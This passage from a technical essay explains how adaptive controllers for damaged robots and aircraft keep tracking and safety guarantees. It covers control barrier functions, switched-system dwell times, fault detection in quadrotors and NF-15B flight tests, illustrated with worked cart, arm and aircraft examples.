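where σ is now a small positive constant. The pull stops gains from growing indefinitely, but it also makes the controller forget. If the pilot holds a command of zero for a long time, the error is zero and only the leak acts. The damaged aircraft, with a = 1 and b = 1, becomes unstable once kₓ has leaked past −1, and the controller has to relearn its gains as the pitch rate grows. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modifications to regularization in machine learning, which discourages extreme parameter values. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that, with unmodelled dynamics, the resulting guarantees are no longer global. They cover only some starting conditions.

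Dydek and colleagues' controller has a safeguard that the MH-96 lacked. When an actuator reaches its limit, it produces an error that no change of gain can fix, and a controller that tries to learn from this error will learn something false. Since the limits are known, Dydek's controller calculates how much of the error they cause and adapts only to the rest.

NASA took a more conservative approach with its Space Launch System rocket, where most of the control does not depend on learning. NASA (2015) describes a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive addition, which responds more strongly when the tracking error becomes excessive and less strongly when it detects undesirable oscillations. In 2013, engineers tested the system on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

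Theorists are still working out how much error in a self-model's structure an adaptive controller can tolerate. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) points out that Cusumano and Poolla solved a general version of the problem in 1988, but with bounds that grow so fast with the uncertainty that they guarantee only negligible robustness. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves a stability result for certainty-equivalent control of a broad class of nonlinear plants with random noise. The neglected part of the dynamics, η, may depend on the state and the input as long as

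|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖),

where Y and U collect the outputs and inputs on which the next output depends, and δ is below a threshold δ₀.

The result is also relevant to agents whose self-model is a neural network, since η can represent the network's errors. A larger network may fit the body better and so reduce η, but it may also respond more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which can lower δ₀. A more accurate self-model could therefore leave the controller with less room for the remaining errors, and nobody has yet worked out how the two effects balance for a given network.

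## How constraints fare during relearning

The proof for the adaptive aircraft guarantees that its tracking error shrinks to zero, but the pitch rate may go well past the command while the error is shrinking. This is acceptable for a target, since an aircraft that pitches too fast for two seconds and then settles has still reached it. A constraint on pitch rate has to hold the whole time, because pitching too fast even briefly could tear off a wing.

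An agent can behave badly for any finite time and, if it survives, still bring the state towards a target value eventually, but a constraint has to hold at every moment, so a single violation breaks it. A constraint needs a guarantee about the state alone. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the usual stability guarantee covers the state and the estimation error jointly, so the state may grow large before it settles, as long as the estimation error falls.

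Mistakes are also more useful for learning to reach a target than for learning to respect a constraint. A cart that stops 2 m short of its target can measure the miss and use it to correct its self-model. A robot that falls off a platform gets an equally good measurement of where the edge is, but too late to use it.

### Safe sets and barrier conditions

Control engineers write a constraint as a function h of the state x. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and h is zero on the set's boundary. If a robot must stay within 1 m of a platform's centre line, one suitable function is h(x) = 1 − x², where x is the robot's distance from the line in metres.

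The agent has to act before h reaches zero. A control barrier function is an h for which, at every state in the safe set, the agent has some action that gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Take α(h) = 2h, with time in seconds. When h is 1, it may fall at a rate of up to 2 per second. When h is 0.1, it may fall at only 0.2 per second, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. An agent that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves.

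In practice, the condition works as a filter. One controller proposes an action that serves the objective, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition. A larger reward for speed changes the proposal but not the filter. However, the filter uses the self-model to predict dh/dt, so if the self-model is wrong, the filter can let through an action that takes the agent out of the safe set.

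### A cart with weakened brakes

A cart approaches a wall at 2 m/s. At speed v, with brakes that slow it by a m/s every second, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2a).

The cart's self-model gives a = 4 m/s², so the cart allows 0.5 m to stop. Damage has reduced the true value to 2 m/s², so the cart now needs 1.0 m. If it brakes as late as its self-model allows, it is still moving at 1.4 m/s when it reaches the wall. The cart could measure its braking strength when it starts to brake, but by then it is too close to the wall to stop in time.

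Suppose the designer knows that the brakes will always manage at least 1.5 m/s². If the cart plans for that worst case, it brakes at 1.33 m and stops safely, but 0.33 m earlier than necessary. If obstacles may appear 1 m ahead, the worst-case rule also limits the cart to 1.73 m/s, although it could safely travel at 2 m/s. The designer has to impose this caution while the brakes are still at full strength and the cart needs only 0.5 m to stop.

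The cart can recover some of this room by testing its brakes early. Suppose it brakes fully for a tenth of a second while the wall is still 3 m away, and its speed drops by 0.20 m/s. If that measurement is accurate to within 0.02 m/s, the true braking strength is between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². The cart can then return to 2 m/s and plan for a braking strength of 1.8 m/s².

| Braking strength the cart plans for | Starts braking at | Outcome with a true strength of 2 m/s² |
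|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s², from the old self-model | 0.50 m | Hits the wall at 1.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s², the worst case | 1.33 m | Stops 0.33 m short |
| 1.8 m/s², the worst case after a test | 1.11 m | Stops 0.11 m short |
| 2 m/s², the true value | 1.00 m | Stops at the wall |

The test reduces what the agent loses by being cautious by two thirds. It also shows that an agent can be safe if it knows a range that contains the true value, even if it doesn't know the exact value.

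### Staying safe with a wrong estimate

Adaptive control barrier functions keep the agent inside a safe set while it is still learning. Taylor and Ames consider machines of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u,

where u is the action, f, F and g are known, and θ is a list of unknown constants. The safe set may depend on θ, so the agent enforces the safe set that belongs to its current estimate θ̂. At each moment, it needs an action for which

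(∂h/∂x)(f + Fλ + gu) ≥ 0, where λ = θ̂ − Γ(∂h/∂θ)ᵀ

and Γ sets the learning rate. The λ term allows for the movement of the safe set as the estimate changes.

The simplest case analysed is dx/dt = θ + u, with h = 1 − x². Here x could be the robot's sideways position relative to the centre of its platform, θ the unknown speed at which a damaged wheel pulls it sideways, and u the sideways speed at which it steers. The condition becomes −2x(θ̂ + u) ≥ 0, where θ̂ is the robot's estimate of θ, so the robot may not make any move that it estimates would take it further from the centre. The learning rule is dθ̂/dt = 2γx, where γ is the learning rate. Whenever the robot is to the right of centre, it raises its estimate of the rightward pull, whatever the true pull is.

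This rule can keep the robot safe without teaching it the truth. Suppose the robot starts at the centre with an error of 1 m/s in its estimate and steers at u = −θ̂, to cancel the pull it expects. Solving the equations shows that it swings from side to side forever, as does its estimate, and that it gets at most 1/√(2γ) metres from the centre. With γ = 2, it never gets further than 0.5 m. With γ = 0.5 it just touches the edges, and with γ = 0.25 it falls off. (If it also steered towards the centre, the swings would die down.)

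The general theorem makes the same demand on the learning rate. If the initial estimation error is at most c, the smallest eigenvalue of Γ must be at least

c²/(2h),

with h measured at the start. For the robot with an error of up to 1 m/s, this means a rate of 0.5 at the centre but 2.6 if it starts 0.9 m out. The closer an agent is to the boundary when its body changes, the faster it has to learn. Given a fast enough rate, the state stays in the safe set for the current estimate. The agent's movements do not need to be varied, and the estimate does not have to converge or even stay bounded.

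Taylor and Ames simulated a car that had to keep at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Its initial estimates of three friction coefficients were ten times too high, which is dangerous because it overestimates how much friction will slow the car. A simple speed controller broke the limit, but adding the adaptive filter prevented this. In the best-performing version, the car stayed safe and held its desired speed when it could. That version kept two estimates of the same friction, one for the speed target and one for the distance limit, because the two learning rules can pull a single estimate in opposite directions. Such an agent has two self-models that may disagree, and neither has to be accurate.

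### Margins for what the agent does not know

Taylor and Ames's condition never lets an agent move towards the boundary, by its own estimate, so the agent can use little of its safe set. They show that putting −α(h) back on the right-hand side does not work. In the platform example, a controller that uses the extra freedom settles into an oscillation that carries the agent past the edge, whatever the learning rate. They instead make h constant away from the boundary, so that the filter acts only near it. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows that this can make the control signal flicker as the filter switches on and off.

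Lopez and colleagues allow the agent to approach the boundary but move the boundary inwards. If the estimation error cannot exceed ϑ, the agent has to stay where

h ≥ ϑ²/(2γ),

and the filter requires dh/dt, calculated with the corrected estimate λ, to be at least −α(h − ϑ²/(2γ)). (With several unknowns, the margin is ½ϑᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ.) They prove that the state stays inside this tightened set, and therefore inside the original one. On the platform, with ϑ = 1 and γ = 5, the margin is 0.1 and the robot can use 95 cm on each side. If the error bound is halved, the margin falls to a quarter of its size and the robot can use almost 99 cm.

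To lower the bound, the agent uses set membership identification, keeping every parameter value that fits all its data to within a chosen tolerance. The range of values can only shrink. In a simulation, an aircraft with two unknown aerodynamic coefficients flew half a loop without exceeding a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second. The ranges for the coefficients shrank by 63.0% and 90.5%, and the aircraft could use 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. On a gentler path, the ranges shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the movement provided little information about one of the coefficients. With this method, the agent stays safe even without varied movement, but it needs varied movement to recover the lost performance.

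Narrowing the range with new data is reliable only if the body stays the same. Suppose earlier data put a cart's braking strength between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s², and wear then reduces it to 3.7. A new measurement gives 3.5 to 3.9. The values consistent with all the data are now 3.8 to 3.9, which excludes the true value. A larger change would leave no consistent values, which would at least show that something had happened.

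### When learning moves the boundary

A change in an agent's model can put the agent outside its safe set even if its physical state stays the same. Suppose a cart is travelling at 2 m/s, 1.1 m from the wall, and estimates its braking strength at 2 m/s². It needs 1.0 m to stop, so h = 0.1. If a new measurement lowers the estimate to 1.7 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 1.18 m and h drops to −0.08.

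Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, address this problem for "unmatched" uncertainty, which means unknown effects that the controls cannot cancel directly, such as a force on a part that no motor drives. The earlier methods account for the moving boundary through λ, but λ contains the slope of the very barrier function that the designer is trying to construct. Lopez and Slotine return to certainty equivalence. The designer finds a barrier function h_θ for each possible θ, as if θ were known, so that some action always satisfies

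(∂h_θ/∂x)(f − Δᵀθ + gu) ≥ −α(h_θ),

where −Δᵀθ is the unknown part of the motion. The agent then uses the barrier function for its current estimate, with the same kind of margin as in the 2020 method.

A change in the estimate θ̂ can lower h, as it did for the cart, so inserting the estimate alone would not be safe. The method therefore multiplies the learning rate by a factor that rises whenever learning reduces the safety margin. In the proof, this factor also multiplies h, and its growth exactly offsets the loss. The state then stays in the safe set for the current estimate, and the agent does not need to vary its movements. The factor may grow too large in practice, and a version that lowers it again guarantees only that the state stays within a somewhat larger set. Lopez and Slotine report no simulation and leave experiments to future work.

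### Recovering the lost room

In the previous section's aircraft example, the pitch rate could be exactly right while the self-model was still wrong. Fisher and colleagues use this to shrink the safety margin without learning the true parameters. Their controller makes the machine follow a reference model, and the safety margin depends on the gap between the two. Whenever the machine is closer to the boundary than the reference model, the reference model's h must be at least as large as the gap between their values of h. For example, if the reference model has h = 0.4 and the machine has h = 0.3, the gap is 0.1 and the condition holds. As tracking improves, the safety margin shrinks even without varied movement, and after a finite time only a small amount chosen by the designer remains.

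The safe set has to be wide enough for the initial uncertainty. Otherwise, the reference model and the machine could be near opposite sides of it, and steering one to safety would push the other out. In the simulation, opposing parts of the boundary were at least 2.00 units apart and the largest possible tracking error was 1.41, in a measure that combines position and speed. If the error bound had exceeded 2.00, the designer would have had to shrink the uncertainty, cut the narrow region out of the safe set or relax the constraint.

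Fisher and colleagues also offer a filter that avoids this requirement and works when actuator strength is known only to lie within a positive range. Far from the boundary, the filter computes its command as if adaptation has succeeded. Close to the boundary, it computes the command for the worst possible parameters, and in between it blends the two commands.

They tested both methods on a simulated mass attached to a spring and damper of unknown strength. The commanded path ended inside a pillar, so following it fully would have violated the constraint. All the methods kept the mass out of the pillar. The 2019 and 2020 methods kept it at a distance that depended on how uncertain the parameters were, while the new ones let it approach as the tracking error fell. The filter still worked when the mass was also unknown, although its commands flickered when the controller updated 100 times a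 second. Adding set membership identification stopped the flicker and also made the 2020 method much less conservative.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, returns to a single estimate for both the objective and the constraint. The learning rule comes from a combined quantity,

−ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃,

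where V is a Lyapunov function for the target, κ is its weight and θ̃ is the estimation error. The first term becomes infinite at the boundary of the safe set, so if the total stays finite, the agent cannot reach the boundary. The part of the learning rule that comes from this term is proportional to 1/(h(1 + h)). That is 0.5 when h is 1 and about 99 when h is 0.01, so the agent learns fastest when it is in most danger. The filter itself is the ordinary barrier condition with θ̂ in place of θ. Kamaldar proves that the agent stays safe without varied movement, even if measurements of how fast the state is changing have bounded errors. Varied movement makes the estimate converge as well.

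Three simulations compare this method with a controller that always plans for the worst case:

| Simulation | Worst-case controller | Composite method |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another, unknown drag: average distance beyond the limit | 6.27 m | 0.53 m |
| The same car: smallest distance beyond the limit | 2.81 m | 0.17 m |
| Robot passing an obstacle, unknown drift: time to reach the target | 8.40 s | 7.42 s |
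| Drone flying through a 0.4 m gap, unknown crosswind | Failed | Stayed safe |

The car's estimates never converged to the true drag, because it drove at a nearly constant speed, but it still kept its distance.

These results make a good case that worst-case planning leaves more clearance than necessary, but the extra clearance also protects against errors that nobody modelled. A car 2.81 m clear of its limit can absorb an error that a car 0.17 m clear of it may not. The guaranteed clearance is smaller still. If the combined quantity never exceeds s, the theory only ensures that h stays above e⁻ˢ/(1 − e⁻ˢ), which is about 0.007 for s = 5. The proof also assumes that the agent acts and learns continuously. A cart travelling at 2 m/s with 100 updates a second moves 0.02 m between updates, so if h were a distance in metres, the cart could cross that margin before the controller's next update.

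### Damage outside the assumed family

All six methods assume that the true change lies in a known parametric family, meaning that the designer knows how the unknown quantities enter the equations. They also assume that the designer has some bound on the size of these quantities and that the quantities stay constant while the agent learns. Kamaldar notes that the proof still holds if the bound is too large, but not if it is too small.

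| Method | What the designer must know in advance | Can actuator strength be unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Ames | A bound on the initial estimation error | No |
| Lopez and colleagues | A range for each parameter | No |
| Lopez and Slotine | A range, and a barrier function for every value in it | No |
| Fisher and colleagues, buffer | A range, and a safe set wide enough for it | No |
| Fisher and colleagues, filter | Ranges for the parameters and for actuator strength | Yes |
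| Kamaldar | A bound on the overall size of the parameters | No |

Weakened brakes are a common kind of damage, but none of these proofs fully covers the cart. Most of them require g, the effect of the controls, to be known. The filter of Fisher and colleagues allows g to be unknown but does not account for limits on how hard an actuator can push, such as the maximum braking force that makes the cart's case difficult. They leave those limits to future work.

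A structural change can mislead an agent even when its parametric model fits the data. Suppose the damaged brakes slow the cart by 2 m/s² but now take 0.2 seconds to engage. At 2 m/s, the cart travels 0.4 m before they engage and 1.0 m afterwards, for a total of 1.4 m. If the cart's self-model has no variable for the delay, fitting it to this stop gives a braking strength of 1.43 m/s², which predicts the correct distance. But at 1 m/s, the same self-model predicts a stopping distance of 0.35 m when the true distance is 0.45 m. If the cart slows to 1 m/s and starts braking 0.35 m from the wall, it will hit the wall, even though it learned from accurate data.

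### Limits set by the world and limits set by the body

"Do not hit the wall" means the same thing after any damage, though the speeds and braking distances that satisfy it change. The cart will therefore not hit the wall as long as it stays in the safe set for its current estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If d − v²/(2a) is never negative, then the distance d is never negative either, whatever positive value the estimate a takes, so the cart never goes through the wall.

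A limit such as "do not exceed 10 newton-metres of torque" refers to the body. Suppose a gearbox can withstand 10 newton-metres, and the engineer stores the limit as a motor current. A stronger replacement motor makes that current limit too high, just as larger wheels did with the cart's speed limit in turns per second. Relearning the self-model fixes this if the engineer also stored the limit as a torque.

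Now suppose an impact cracks the gearbox, so that it can withstand only 6 newton-metres. A cracked gearbox may turn exactly like a sound one until it breaks, so the robot may learn nothing about the gearbox's strength by moving. If the robot still estimates the strength at 10, a torque of 8 is inside the safe set for that estimate. A guarantee about that set can hold until the gearbox fails. To set the limit correctly, someone has to inspect the part or supply its strength from another source.

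The reason for a limit determines what it should become on a new body. Suppose an engineer limits a robot arm's torque to 10 newton-metres to protect people nearby. If the arm is 0.5 m long, that torque produces a force of 20 newtons at the tip. If the arm breaks and an operator refits it at half the length, the same torque produces 40 newtons, so the limit would have to drop to 5 newton-metres to give the same protection. If the limit were there to protect the gearbox, it should stay at 10, because the load on the gearbox depends on the torque and not on the arm's length. A stored value of 10 does not show which reason applies. And if damage removes a joint, a limit on its angle is satisfied automatically, even if its purpose was to keep the leg away from a cable that another leg can now reach.

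Recovery also tends to push a robot towards the limits of its body. If a six-legged robot loses two legs and the others share its weight equally, each carries 50% more. Most of Zhang's recovered soft robots strained their structure more. Zhang's rule against added strain restricted which gaits a robot could keep, but not which ones it could try, because a gait's strain couldn't be measured until the robot tried it.

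### Trials a damaged robot can afford

Robots that recover by trial and error often have no parametric family to rely on, and they may discover by falling that a gait is unsafe. After losing a hind leg, Koos and colleagues' robot tipped over in about a dozen of the 25 tests in a run. Cully and colleagues scored implausible readings as zero, which steers the search away from similar gaits, but only after the robot has flipped. Domberg and Schildbach likewise penalized their model car for hitting the track boundary, but enough speed could in principle outweigh the penalty.

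In a stricter search, the robot would predict the risk of each trial and refuse any above a limit, but even small risks add up. If each gait has a 2% chance of toppling the robot, the chance of at least one fall is 40% over 25 trials and 15% over 8. Using fewer trials therefore makes the search safer. To keep the total risk over 25 trials below 5%, each trial would need a risk of about 0.2%. The robot would have to complete about 1,500 trials without falling to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, so it cannot get this evidence from the trials it is trying to make safe. It has to rely on a model instead, and the damage has made its old model unreliable.

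The robot can begin with trials whose failure would do little harm. It can shift its weight slightly while all its remaining feet are on the ground, or move one leg while it is lying down, and use the results to narrow the range of possible damage before it tries to walk. The cart's early brake test worked for the same reason. With 3 m of clear floor ahead, the cart could find out how weak its brakes were while it still had room to stop.

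## When a guarantee survives a sudden change

The guarantees for targets and constraints assume that the unknown quantities stay constant while the agent learns them. A snapped part changes them suddenly, and another may snap before the agent has recovered. Control engineers treat damage like this as a switch in a switched system. *Stabilizing switching signals* (Kundu and Chatterjee, 2017) defines a switched system as a family of systems plus a signal that selects which one is active at each moment. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) gives the everyday example of a car with a manual gearbox, where the throttle has a different effect in each gear. For a damaged agent, the family contains the healthy body and every damaged version of it, each under whatever controller is running.

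### How two stable systems make an unstable one

Suppose a robot arm has a springy joint that pulls it towards a resting position. Its distance x from that position obeys

d²x/dt² + 0.2 dx/dt + kx = 0,

where the stiffness k is 10 when the joint is healthy and 1 when a loose wire cuts off one of its motors. The arm settles in either condition. Each half-swing is about 10% smaller than the last with the stiff joint and 27% smaller with the soft one.

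Now suppose the wire makes contact whenever the arm swings inwards and loses contact whenever it swings outwards. The stiff joint pulls the arm inwards at high speed, and the soft joint is then slow to stop it. Solving the equation shows that each half-swing is 2.6 times as large as the last and takes about two seconds. A swing of 1 cm grows to more than 1 m in ten seconds.

The danger comes from repeated switching. If a single break lowered k to 1 and k stayed there, the arm would settle. A damaged agent may switch repeatedly because the fault comes and goes, or because the agent keeps changing its controller as its estimate of the damage changes.

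### What jumps at the moment of damage

In the adaptive aircraft, damage changes the ideal gains, so the Lyapunov function V changes before the aircraft's motion or actual gains do. When the elevator lost half its strength, V jumped to 1.6, which allows a tracking error of up to 1.8. If the elevator loses half its remaining strength before the gains have adapted, V jumps to 7.3 and the limit on the error rises to 3.8.

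Damage also shrinks the set of states from which the agent can recover. Suppose the pitch rate x obeys dx/dt = x + bu, where u is the elevator setting and must lie between −1 and 1. Full opposite elevator can stop any pitch rate below 2 when b = 2, but only those below 1 if damage reduces b to 1. If the aircraft is pitching at 1.5 when the elevator weakens, the pitch rate keeps growing even at full opposite elevator, however well the agent learns its new model.

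The region of attraction is the set of states from which a particular controller brings a system back, so it depends on the controller as well as the body. *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control* (2021) compares two controllers on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, after one rotor has failed. A controller that planned ahead using a model of the drone recovered from all 200 random orientations tested. The benchmark controller almost never recovered from a tilt of more than 90 degrees. In *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020), Sun, Baert and colleagues tossed a real quadrotor with only three working rotors into the air, and it recovered.

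### One Lyapunov function for every body

If the same Lyapunov function decreases under every system in the family, it keeps decreasing through any switch, so switching cannot cause instability. This holds even if the agent doesn't know which system is active.

The arm has no such function with its damping of 0.2, since a bad pattern of switching makes it swing ever wider. With a damping of 3, it does have one. Writing v for the arm's velocity, take

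V = 7x² + 3xv + v².

With the soft joint, dV/dt = −3x² + 3xv − 3v². With the stiff joint, dV/dt = −30x² − 15xv − 3v². Both are negative unless the arm is motionless in its resting position, so the arm will settle no matter when the loose wire makes and breaks contact.

Shorten and colleagues review proofs that, for linear systems, a common Lyapunov function is necessary and sufficient for exponential stability under arbitrary switching. Finding one can be hard, because its level curves may be arbitrarily complicated. Designers usually look for a quadratic function like the one above, but some families that are stable under every switching pattern have no common quadratic function. The standard numerical search also works badly for very large families and cannot directly handle infinite ones. Damage can produce an infinite family, since an elevator can lose any fraction of its strength. Every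 system in the family must also be stable by itself, so the guarantee cannot cover damage that the current controller cannot stabilise.

### Waiting long enough between switches

When there is no common function, a designer can give each system its own Lyapunov function and require enough time between switches. Suppose each function falls at a rate of at least λ while its system is active, so that after τ seconds it is at most e^(−λτ) times its starting value. At a switch, the designer changes from one function to another, and the new one may give a higher value for the same state. Let μ be the largest factor by which it can be higher. Over one interval and the switch that ends it,

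V after the switch ≤ μe^(−λτ) × V at the start of the interval.

V shrinks from one switch to the next if μe^(−λτ) is less than 1, which means that

τ > ln(μ)/λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the interval between switches must exceed 1.386/0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds. If switches come every 4 seconds, V falls to at most 54% of its value each time. If they come every 2 seconds, the bound allows V to grow by 47%, although the real system may still settle because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kundu and Chatterjee describe the idea as allowing enough time for the energy injected by switching to dissipate.

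*L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) points out that a common Lyapunov function is the case μ = 1. Then ln(μ) is 0 and the agent doesn't have to wait. For the arm with its original damping, μ is about 10 and λ is 0.2, so the formula gives a required average wait of 11.6 seconds. But V can rise only when the joint stiffens, and counting only those switches reduces the required average to 5.8 seconds.

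The formula also works for an *average* dwell time τ, which permits a limited number of quick switches as long as any period of length T contains no more than N₀ + T/τ switches. Kundu and Chatterjee stress that N₀ is a single allowance for all time and isn't renewed after each burst. However, a minimum interval established by another method may not carry over to the average case. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a bound is long enough as a strict minimum but too short as an average.

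Learning slows the decay that waiting relies on. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse controllers in which an AI agent adapts parameters, switches strategies and revises goals while the machine runs. In their conditions, adaptation, delay and changes of goal each reduce λ. If adaptation and delay each reduce it by 0.1 in the example above, λ drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the required interval rises from 2.8 to 4.6 seconds. In their simulation of two stable systems, without adaptation or delay, the formula gave a limit of 1.30 seconds and the observed limit was about 1.2 seconds.

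A bigger problem for adaptive controllers is that V can stop falling while the gains are still wrong, and waiting longer then won't help. The proof for the aircraft therefore doesn't supply a λ. Varied movement will help if it comes at the right time. According to *Regression Filtration with Resetting to Provide Exponential Convergence of MRAC* (2021), the errors shrink exponentially if the parameters jump before a change of command sets the machine moving. If the jump comes during or after that movement, the theorem guarantees only that the errors end up within some bound. *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026) gives an estimator that finds the exact new values within a fixed time after each jump, if the data are informative and the jumps are far enough apart.

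In *Lyapunov-Equation-Based Stability Analysis for Switched Linear Systems*, Yuan, Lv and colleagues (2021) remove the upward jump by using a Lyapunov function whose weighting changes for a set time after each switch, so that it decreases at the switch as well as between switches. They use this function to prove that an adaptive controller's tracking error goes to zero. But they study machines whose designer schedules the switches and can enforce a minimum time between them, which nobody can do for faults.

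### The delay before detection

Until the agent detects a fault, it runs the old controller on the changed body, and that combination may be unstable. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) distinguishes the detection delay, which ends when the agent detects a fault, from the isolation delay, which ends when it identifies which fault occurred.

*An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) derives a recovery deadline from how fast the error grows. Suppose a drone's tilt doubles every 0.2 seconds after a fault and its recovery controller can handle up to 8 degrees. If the tilt was 1 degree when the fault struck, it reaches 8 degrees after three doublings, so the controller must take over within 0.6 seconds. If the tilt was already 4 degrees, it reaches the limit after one doubling, or 0.2 seconds.

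Repeated faults also lengthen the required dwell time. Let ρ be the fraction of time the machine spends in unstable conditions, where V grows at a rate of up to λᵤ. Kundu and Chatterjee give the condition

τ > ln(μ) / (λ(1 − ρ) − λᵤρ).

With μ = 4, λ = 0.5, λᵤ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the interval rises from 2.8 to 4.0 seconds. If undetected faults take up a third of the time, the denominator is zero, so no interval is long enough.

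Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, measured the benefit of faster failure detection. Their drone treats a motor as failed when it turns at no more than 20% of the commanded speed, and detects a lost propeller by comparing its expected thrust with its actual motion. In simulation, they compared this detector with an earlier one connected to the same type of controller, with 20 flights in each group before takeoff tests.

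| Fault | Detection time, new and earlier detector | Successful flights, new and earlier detector |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller lost while hovering | 0.105 s and 0.216 s | 100% and 100% |
| Motor stopped while hovering | 0.032 s and 0.207 s | 100% and 100% |
| Propeller lost while flying a figure of eight | 0.184 s and 0.253 s | 90% and 60% |
| Motor stopped while flying a figure of eight | 0.028 s and 0.225 s | 100% and 70% |
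| Either fault during takeoff | 0.020 s and about 0.19 s | Took off safely; crashed |

A 0.2-second delay did no harm in a hover but was too long near the ground. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The team then struck a propeller of a real hovering drone with a wooden stick, jamming the motor. The drone detected the failure within 27 milliseconds, fell from 1.0 m to 0.45 m and climbed back to 1.0 m while spinning at 11 radians per second, nearly two turns a second. If it had been hovering at half a metre, it would probably have hit the floor.

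Lower detection thresholds detect faults sooner but risk false alarms. After an alarm, the controller stops using the suspect rotor, so a false alarm would leave a healthy drone flying without one of its working rotors. Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed faults in the simulated in-flight tests.

### Prepared models and fallback controllers

An agent can save more time by preparing for damage. Multiple-model adaptive control, as the textbook *Adaptive Control* describes it, keeps a set of fixed models, each with a matching controller. After a fault, a supervisor picks the model that best fits the data and uses its controller. Meanwhile, an adjustable model keeps learning, and the supervisor switches to it once it predicts better than any fixed one. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Narendra and Balakrishnan with developing this approach in 1997 for systems whose parameters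 change suddenly. If none of the prepared models resembles the damaged machine, the supervisor still chooses one, and its controller may not keep the machine stable long enough for the adjustable model to become accurate.

The supervisor also causes a switch whenever it changes models. If two models fit almost equally well, noise could make it alternate between them as fast as the loose wire did. Eslami and Yu prevent this with hysteresis. The supervisor switches one way when a score reaches h and switches back only when the score falls to −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. For h = 0.3 and M = 0.2, that is 3 seconds, slightly more than the 2.8 seconds the earlier example needed.

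A Simplex architecture uses a fallback controller that designers have certified in advance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally drives the machine. A decision module checks for unsafe actions, hands control to the simpler, high-assurance fallback when necessary, and hands it back when the machine is safe and stable. The switch to the fallback has to happen while the state is still inside the fallback's region of attraction, so the decision module must intervene early if the certified region is small.

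In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and treat them as a switched system. The robot works out safe regions for its current situation and can change fallbacks during recovery. This kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults.

A certificate is a proof about a particular model of the body, and damage can make that model wrong. A fallback controller guaranteed to stop a cart in 0.5 m with healthy brakes is not guaranteed to do so with weak ones. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that designers must also check what the main and fallback controllers share. If both rely on the same sensor, power supply or processor, one fault can disable both.

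### Two flight tests on a modified F-15

NASA tested adaptation to sudden changes on a heavily modified F-15 with an extra pair of small wings, called canards, near the front. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flights in which engineers made the aircraft less stable by abruptly changing how the canards responded to its angle to the airflow. A neural network then adjusted the controller to bring the aircraft's response back towards that of a reference model.

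Engineers measured the phase margin, which is the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. For the largest change they tested both with and without adaptation, adaptation raised the margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. At the frequencies where they measured it, those margins are equivalent to about 0.15 and 0.21 seconds of extra delay. The improvement is proportionally smaller in seconds because the adapted loop also responds faster.

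The network's weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the aircraft matched its reference model more closely, but the adaptation had raised the loop's gain and reduced its stability margin at high frequencies. The damaged aircraft was starting to lose its safety margin by matching a reference model designed for the healthy one. Bosworth suggests letting the reference model adapt too.

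*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which engineers froze one of the aircraft's two moving tail surfaces. Pushing or pulling the stick then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation and rated the handling, with lower numbers being better. Adaptation improved the pitch response but did not consistently improve the ratings. One pilot gave roll control a 7 in two of three tests because the aircraft tended to oscillate. A larger value of one network weight would have corrected this, but the roll errors were inside the dead zone, so the network never learned from them.

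The pilots also adapted. One of them rated the two parts of the task 6 and 5 when first flying with the frozen surface and without adaptation from the network. Later, with the same fault, the ratings had improved to 3 and 3. That left the network little room to help, so the test is weaker evidence about its adaptation than the designers had hoped.

### When the old target is out of reach

Some damage makes the target impossible to reach. With b = 1 and elevator settings limited to ±1, the aircraft cannot hold a pitch rate above 1, so it cannot follow a command of 1.5.

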